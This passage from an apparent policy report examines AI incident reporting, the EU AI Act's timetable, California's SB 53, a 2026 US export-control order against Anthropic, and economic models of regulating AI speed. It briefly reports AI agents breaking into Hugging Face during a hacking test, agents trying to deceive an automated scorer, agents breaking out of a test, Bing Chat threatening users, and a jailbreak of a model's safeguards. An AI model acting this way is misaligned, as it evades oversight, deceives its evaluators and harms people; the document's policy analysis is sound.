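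- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

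The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

It is doubtful whether the definition covers the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents did defeat OpenAI's controls, and the test measured hacking, not deception. But many of them were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. The definition is even less likely to cover a sycophantic chatbot that harmed many users slightly.

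The reporting deadline in SB 53 also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not push developers to look for incidents. Anthropic did not discover its April breach until July, so it could have reported the breach in early August and still met the deadline.

A California report needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require the logs or the analysis of causes that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary. The state must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The law lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but does not name other developers as recipients.

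The public knows very little about how many reports have arrived. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the official page for the reporting portal, gives no count. The state must publish anonymised, combined summaries every year from 2027, according to *CA SB 53*, a guide to the law by the security company ObjectSecurity. A low number in the first summary could mean few serious incidents happened, few met the definition, or developers did not report them.

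No authority in the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied is responsible for combining reports from different developers. If the same fault caused minor harm through five companies' models, each company might see only a small share of the harm. Some financial regulations require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause. A regulator could do the same across AI developers, but only if developers report minor incidents as well as serious ones. Enforcement is also weak outside the EU. Of the 27 reporting provisions the researchers found, 19 set no consequence for failing to report.

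### What transfers from aviation and medicine?

In the United States, NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can describe a mistake to an agency that does not punish them. People who report also get limited immunity from enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting works best when both the people who report and the regulator want the problem solved. Pilots have an obvious reason to want this because they are on the plane. An AI company loses customers and reputation after a serious failure, but other people may suffer most of the harm.

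Aviation's investigation methods transfer to AI more easily than its incentives do. Investigators use a standard scheme that traces an accident from the immediate mistake back through working conditions and supervision to management decisions. Ezell and colleagues based their analysis of AI agents on this approach. Applied to OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the scheme would cover the agents' break-in, the advice to let the test continue, and the rules that allowed staff to give that advice.

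Drug safety is closer to ordinary chatbot use, because millions of people take a product under conditions its maker doesn't control. Even when most reactions go unreported, a few reports of a rare and distinctive reaction can alert a regulator, who can then commission a proper study. Reports are much less useful for a harm that is already common, such as depression, because a few extra cases don't stand out. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and companies' own data for harms that are common or too private to report.

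A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that people will report them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions. Processing reports is also expensive. The US cybersecurity agency expected its compulsory scheme to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably exceed the cost.

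Evidence of how much reporting itself improves safety is more limited than reporting's reputation suggests. Mengesha and colleagues credit incident monitoring with improvements in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and Bommasani and colleagues refer to evidence that it can prevent costly accidents and recalls, but neither paper estimates the size of the effect. Such an estimate would be hard to produce for aviation because engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

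AI has one advantage over both fields. A single good report can lead a developer to correct a hosted model for every user within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. However, a report about one version may not apply to the next.

### Secrecy, immunity and public accountability

Companies have some good reasons to want their reports kept confidential. A detailed account of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and a company that expects a lawsuit after every report will describe as little as it can. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. India's AI guidelines go further and propose a national database where incidents can be reported without threat of penalty.

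The argument against keeping incidents secret is that people cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, or seek compensation for the harm it causes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from technology, and they argue that policy should often favour public disclosure. Confidential reporting also leaves the company in control of what the public is told.

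Anonymity is a weak compromise when only a few companies build frontier models. If a summary described an attack by hundreds of agents on a site that hosts AI models in enough detail to be useful, readers could tell that the company was OpenAI. Other developers would learn little from a summary vague enough to hide that. A yearly summary is also slow, since the lead among frontier models usually changes several times a year.

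Immunity suits pilots better than AI developers. In aviation, it mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes and does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI developer is a company that decides how much to spend on safety, and broad immunity would reduce its financial incentive to spend enough. Protecting employees who know about a failure makes more sense. SB 53 partly does this by forbidding frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

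Under a better arrangement, the regulator could receive a full confidential report at once, other developers a technical warning within days, and the public an account once the flaw is repaired. Software companies already handle security flaws in roughly this way. Bommasani and colleagues suggest one part of this arrangement, letting agencies share anonymised findings with other companies. The penalty for hiding an incident should also be clearly heavier than any penalty for the incident itself, because otherwise companies may be better off staying silent.

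### Near misses and the first catastrophe

The most serious limit of incident reporting is that society learns from a harm only after someone has suffered it. That may be acceptable for a faulty chatbot, but not for an engineered pandemic. Supporters reply that people can also learn from near misses, before any harm occurs. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June.

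Existing laws make little use of near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes them, and California covers them only through its clause on deceptive models. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss but leaves the developer to judge whether one requires action. According to Schwab and colleagues, the developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss seriously undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. South Korea has stricter guidance, under which a firm should report immediately if a serious AI incident may occur, but this guidance is voluntary and applies only to financial companies.

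Regulators have some reason to hesitate, because nearly any odd behaviour by a model could count as a near miss. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields, and they advise starting with a narrow set of harms. However, they also want a system that can detect dangers nobody has foreseen, and a narrow list is likely to miss some of them. Defining reportable events by what the agent did, regardless of what harm might have followed, could ease this conflict. For example, developers could report every case in which an agent gains access to a system outside its permitted environment. This rule would not necessarily produce too many reports, since Anthropic found only three such incidents in a large search of its test records.

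Reporting near misses can help prevent only catastrophes that give some warning. A criminal who uses a new model to make a weapon may succeed on the first serious attempt, and an agent that hides its actions well will leave nothing to report. Reports can also arrive too late, depending on which event starts the deadline. A report due 15 days after OpenAI's alert of 27 June could have arrived on 12 July, a day after agents began extracting data from Hugging Face. Under the same deadline, a report on the message board, which OpenAI staff noticed around 26 May, would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the extraction began.

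## Why do laws arrive late, and should they wait for evidence?

Laws on AI arrive late because legislatures take years to negotiate them, companies hold most of the evidence and regulators have few technical staff. Some of the delay is also a political choice. In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the duties in its AI Act by 16 months, six days before they were due to apply. Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after releasing them. Whether a government should wait for evidence depends largely on how much harm a rule would do if it turned out to be unnecessary, so a duty to publish test results needs less evidence than a ban.

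### Where the time goes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of the time in between went on ordinary lawmaking, in which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states each had to agree on a position and then bargain with each other. Work continued after the law passed. The Act provides for an advisory forum of companies and public-interest groups, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

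Regulators also depend on companies for facts. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to the Commission's AI Office, as the AI Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had no overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

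Technical staff are scarce too. The US office that tests frontier models, originally the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the office's capacity, and how cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency. Hiring would help, but even skilled testers can fall behind, as the UK's AISI did when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network.

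### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2027

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme.

ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Six days later, the member states agreed on a position that left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. In June 2023, Parliament included specific duties for developers of the underlying models in its version. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. The final agreement in December was a compromise that requires developers to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks and report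 serious incidents.

| Date | Stage of the law | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states agree on a position | ChatGPT, launched six days earlier |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for general-purpose models | GPT-4 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach agreement | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
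| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply | o1 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | o3 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment postpones the high-risk duties | Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI sexual images made without consent applies | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | – |

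GPT-4 was still the leading model when negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act. By January 2026, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 90 times as long as GPT-4's, and the European Commission still could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Fast technology explains only part of this timetable. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models late, yet these have applied since August 2025 (CMS, 2026). The high-risk duties were in the first draft and will apply last, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Hiring software did not change too fast for these duties to keep up. They rely on technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished, and the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

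The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, but the final text appeared only nine days before the original deadline. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, had advised companies to plan for both dates. According to the National Law Review, the new date applies to systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The law firm Cooley explains that the amendment that postponed these duties also introduced new bans. One, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply about four months after the amendment entered into force. EU legislators can evidently act quickly on a harm that voters understand and few companies defend. However, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the guidelines for this ban are still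 a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The Commission has strong new formal powers over general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office used the mildest of its powers first, sending formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources and relayed by Newsit in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

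Any such case would test whether the Act covers the summer's attacks. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the attacks happened during testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The drafters had mainly considered products that companies sell, so the text does not clearly address the first major incidents.

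### A threshold that measures training

A law on frontier models needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Engineers estimate the figure for a language model with a simple formula:

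Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. If its developer then lets the model write 100 times as much reasoning before each answer, it may become much better at hard problems, including dangerous ones, but its training figure stays the same. Reasoning models made this a practical problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks. By the same formula, the initial training of R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

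Thresholds still have defenders, including Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The main practical advantage of a threshold is that a developer can calculate the amount of computation before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The AI Act also lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, so the EU can correct the rule without passing a new law, but someone at the AI Office still has to notice that a model below the threshold is dangerous. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives adds an annual revenue test of 500 million dollars. This test spares small companies, but revenue measures danger even less directly than computation does.

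### State laws and a divided Congress

American states have moved faster than the EU by requiring less. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Like New York's RAISE Act, it makes the largest frontier developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds that an Illinois law will soon require independent audits, and that California will start designating the organisations that verify AI risks.

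Congress has passed no comparable law, and technology companies have lobbied for a federal standard that would override the states' rules. The Senate rejected a broad version of this idea 99 to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. *Broadband Breakfast's AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands (2026)* quotes Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who warned that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". State laws become entrenched much as technologies do, because companies build their compliance around them and legislators defend what they have passed.

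### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for federal oversight of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners.

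On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the government could act so fast because export-control law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public draft or comment period. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

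The order's legal basis was doubtful. People who use a hosted model never receive the model itself, and according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, nothing in the statute or regulations establishes such access as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not examine its reasoning.

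The two sides also disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, claimed that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the method exposed several software flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

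Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless. In a letter on 26 June, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The order led to a specific fix within weeks, which no AI statute has yet done. But if Anthropic's tests were sound, the government shut down one company's model over an ability that competitors' models also had. It could act in a day because it skipped steps that might have revealed this, such as publishing its evidence or asking independent testers to compare the models. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a federal law, which leaves the government to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions".

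The episode also weakened the voluntary framework. The order came even though Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, therefore asks how voluntary such reviews are. Companies may still take part, but they now have reason to worry about how officials will use the findings.

### What Washington has done since

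On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two binding safety bills through the Senate. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

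There was more government activity in October, but no new law. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", whose head promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, which CAISSI and two other agencies published on 16 October. The agencies advise developers to limit agents' network access and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach.

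The elections on 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both houses from January. The new Congress may take up the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. Six more states will have Democratic governors and legislatures, so the states may well act first again.

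### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting argue that a government that regulates a danger before understanding it will probably regulate the wrong thing. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing law until researchers know the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk cannot guide policy because they are not based on past data.

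The AI Act's first draft is good evidence for waiting. The Commission's detailed 2021 scheme barely addressed the models that dominated the field two years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same risk for 2023 and 2024. He recalls that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law could have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

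However, because the AI Act was already under negotiation, legislators could add general-purpose models to it within a year of GPT-4's release. If they had started a new law in 2023 and taken as long as they did over the AI Act, that law would have entered into force in 2026.

### How waiting can keep evidence away

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to requiring so much that regulators never get the means to collect it. They argue that the available evidence is biased, because developers choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers could not learn from the fault. If lawmakers wait for public evidence of such faults, companies have a reason to withhold it.

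A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in which Bommasani and others argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its seventeen authors had business affiliations that the article did not list, including one at Meta.

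The affiliations should have been public, but the similar wording does not make the AI demand for evidence as unreasonable as the tobacco one. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, so the demand for more was a pretext. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

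A simple calculation shows that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose that a rule adopted now would prevent a certain harm. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the net loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of the rule if it is not. Acting now is better on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a danger would, hypothetically, cause a loss of 50 billion dollars, a rule that costs 2 billion is worth adopting when the danger has more than about a 4% chance of being real. A rule that costs 20 billion needs a chance of about 29%. So Bommasani and colleagues are right that a costly commitment requires more evidence, and Casper and colleagues are right that a cheap one requires little.

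The formula leaves out what a government might learn by waiting. Waiting is more attractive if good evidence will arrive before the harm, but that is less likely if companies don't have to disclose anything. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more to meet them.

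### Rules that produce evidence

California's report on frontier AI policy, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, takes a similar approach. Bommasani was one of its lead writers, which suggests that his 2024 article was less hostile to early rules than Casper and colleagues feared. The report recommends that developers disclose their safety practices, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that outsiders be able to test models and learn about incidents. These measures let developers release models while giving legislators a basis for stricter rules later. SB 53 adopted several of them.

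Disclosure rules have had modest results so far. California has yet to publish its first summary of incident reports, and in the EU Virkkunen had to ask how many incidents had happened. Regulators can rely on these reports only if somebody can check whether they are complete, for instance by inspecting a company's logs. Such checks require technical staff that regulators lack.

Amodei's essay describes Anthropic's move from supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois to seeking stricter rules. By June 2026, he thought that Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger of cyberattacks undeniable and that governments were at least a year behind. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the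 government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

Anthropic has a large stake in such a law. It already employs many safety researchers, so mandatory tests might burden smaller rivals more. It also promised substantial money to promote its proposals. But the tests could delay its own products, so self-interest does not clearly explain the essay.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is better evidence of what the company would accept. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and could do so only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The bill would override some state laws, including SB 53, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.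 Anthropic then promised to revise the clause on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

Anthropic's experience in June may partly explain why the essay and the bill differ. Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and a court hearing would provide one. But a model that spreads a cyberattack can do great damage while a court decides whether the risk is imminent. A short suspension that expires unless a court extends it would protect companies against arbitrary orders without leaving the model in use during the hearing.

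### Is there really a pacing problem?

Marchant's pacing problem assumes that law ought to keep up with technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, disagrees. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. On this view, slow legislation is partly a benefit, because people can find out that a product is useful before frightened legislators can ban it. The usual example is the internet of the 1990s, which grew quickly in the United States under light regulation.

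Ramzanali and Lenhart draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They adapt the programmers' term "technical debt", which means the extra work that a hasty fix creates later. "Regulatory debt" is the burden that builds up when a government stretches old laws over new industries and never replaces them. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a code of fair practice for computerised records. Congress applied those principles to federal agencies the next year, but not to business. Since then it has passed narrow privacy laws, including one on video rentals after a reporter found out what a Supreme Court nominee had watched.

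That gap has lasted more than fifty years, so fast technology cannot be the main reason for it. Congress knew about the problem, had a proposed solution and chose not to adopt it. The EU's 2026 amendment also suggests that delay is often a choice, since legislators postponed some duties and brought in a new ban within months. Speed matters more when a danger is new. For example, no legislature could have written rules in 2021 for agents that cooperate to break out of a test.

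Thierer's argument is most convincing for products whose harms are small, visible and easy to correct. It is weaker if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or if companies know about a harm and the public does not. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce safety tests, competition and data protection. Such an agency would address more of the problem, but the EU's experience suggests it would take years to become effective. They concede that a partial law may be better than none in the meantime.

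Others say there is no gap to fill because existing law already applies to AI. Hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker uses a model, and consumer protection law covers companies that sell chatbots. The FTC's investigation relies on such law, and Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Authorities therefore have some power to act, but consumer protection law mostly deals with false claims or harm that has already happened, and people usually have to be harmed before they can sue. The June order shows what can happen when officials try to use an old law to prevent a new danger.

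### Softer and more adaptable rules

Soft law, meaning standards and promises that nobody can directly enforce, has the great advantage of speed. US agencies published their ten practices for AI agents 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress had passed nothing in that time. No good evidence yet shows whether companies follow those practices, or whether the September accord has changed anything. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes one critic of the June executive order, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who wrote that it "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead".

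A promise can gain legal force indirectly. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and it may consider what the industry had agreed to do. *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) raises this possibility for the September accord. If a company signed the accord and then skipped an audit, its promise could be used against it, but only after someone was harmed and sued.

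Soft law has achieved more where a statute backs it. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains legally binding duties, so a company that refuses to sign must find another way to comply. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI version of FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a government agency. Even with that support, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version without a law or a supervising agency would be weaker.

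Sunset clauses make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces a review of rules that may no longer fit. Under the House draft of June 2026, audit and disclosure duties would end after three years, as would the freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). No law on frontier models has yet run through a sunset period, so there is no evidence of how well the clauses work for such laws. A deadlocked Congress could let useful rules lapse without deciding anything. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the duties in force until Congress votes on them, while still requiring a published review every year.

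Delegation lets experts fill in details that would soon go out of date in a statute. In the EU, the Code of Practice was ready three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were so late that legislators postponed the duties for those systems. A better design would let a regulator issue temporary requirements when the experts miss their deadline, so that unfinished standards would not delay the whole law.

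## Would slower development give more time to foresee harm?

Slower development would give legislators, standards bodies and researchers more time, but that time would help them foresee a harm only if evidence of it was emerging. Such evidence can come from research on existing models and from the experience of people who already use them. If a harm appears only when people use the next model, a delay postpones both the harm and its discovery. The pauses of 2026 gave developers some weeks to strengthen their safeguards, but so far there is little sign that the pauses led to the discovery of harms nobody had foreseen.

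### Learning by waiting and learning by use

An invented example shows why the source of knowledge matters. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. At full scale, it gives society 10 units of benefit a year if it is benign and does 60 units of harm a year if it is not. A government has to plan for two years without knowing which it is.

If the government allows full use at once, a benign technology brings a benefit of 20 over the two years. A harmful one causes harm of 60 in the first year, and the government then stops it. The average net benefit is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.

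The government could instead allow a pilot at a tenth of full scale. If the pilot shows whether the technology is harmful, a benign technology yields a benefit of 1 in the first year and 10 in the second, while a harmful one causes a loss of only 6. The expected net benefit is 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.6.

The government could also forbid all use for a year and pay for research. If the research reveals the truth, the government allows the technology in the second year only if it is benign, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the research reveals nothing, using the technology in the second year would lose 4 on average, so the best choice is never to use it, which is worth 0.

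| Plan | Harm ends when use stops | Harm lasts a second year |
|---|---|---|
| Full use, stopped after a year if harmful | 4 | −8 |
| 10% pilot that reveals the truth | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Waiting, if research reveals the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting, if research reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the results if a harmful technology does the same damage again in the second year, even after the government has stopped it. Full use then becomes the worst plan, while the pilot loses little of its value.

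Real pilots and real research reveal the truth only some of the time. Let r be the chance that the pilot does so and q the chance that research does. A pilot that reveals nothing loses 0.4 on average, so the two plans compare as follows:

Value of the pilot = 8r − 0.4
Value of waiting = 8q

The pilot is better than waiting for laboratory research if its chance of finding the harm is more than 5 percentage points higher. If the harm lasts a second year, the difference must be more than 20 points. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when harm is hard to reverse, and much weaker when laboratory research is unlikely to find it.

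Whether waiting helps depends on the type of harm. Researchers can learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability before anyone outside the company uses it, and the damage from a cyberattack may outlast the model that caused it. Both are reasons to wait. But emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over months of real use, so a year of laboratory work might miss it, as might a pilot that ends too early.

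A pause in AI development also differs from the waiting plan because people go on using the existing models, so evidence from use keeps arriving while developers hold back the next one. A pause can therefore help with a slow harm that current models already cause, but it can't show what people will do with an ability that no current model has.

### Economic models of the right speed

Economists have given opposite advice about speed because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time and, as Koh and Sanguanmoo explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), that this learning does not depend on what regulators or firms decide. Under that assumption, adoption should be gradual because early use adds danger without adding knowledge. Joshua Gans (2025) studies learning that happens only if people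 adopt the technology, so slow adoption also delays learning about its risks. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises this result as generally favouring faster adoption. That advice is most convincing when people can reverse the harm they discover. In the example above, full use changes from a gain of 4 to a loss of 8 if the harm is irreversible.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. Evidence arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes, but nobody can reduce the scale once the firm has increased it. The firm may know things the regulator does not. Its interests also differ from society's, because it captures an unusually large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

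They recommend an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator caps scale at the highest level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, based on what it knows at that point. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap. When new evidence arrives, the regulator uses it to set the next cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however far its interests diverge from society's within the limits of the model. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself, which the cap achieves. The case of a firm that knows more is harder to prove. If such a firm stays below the cap, it does so because it sees some value in keeping the option to stop. Since the firm is less cautious than society, society also gains from that restraint.

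Under a tax, the firm could pay to continue. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a firm that sees no disaster for a while can become just optimistic enough to keep going, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. A hard limit prevents this. The second theorem in their newer paper shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

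None of this shows that AI development should be slower than it is. The right cap could be high if the regulator were confident that the technology was safe, and the theorems do not specify its value. They also leave out rival firms and foreign governments. The cap depends on what the regulator knows, which is a serious weakness when the European Commission learns of some incidents from the press. The assumption that nobody can reduce the scale fits open-weight models better than hosted ones.

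### How much safety would a delay buy?

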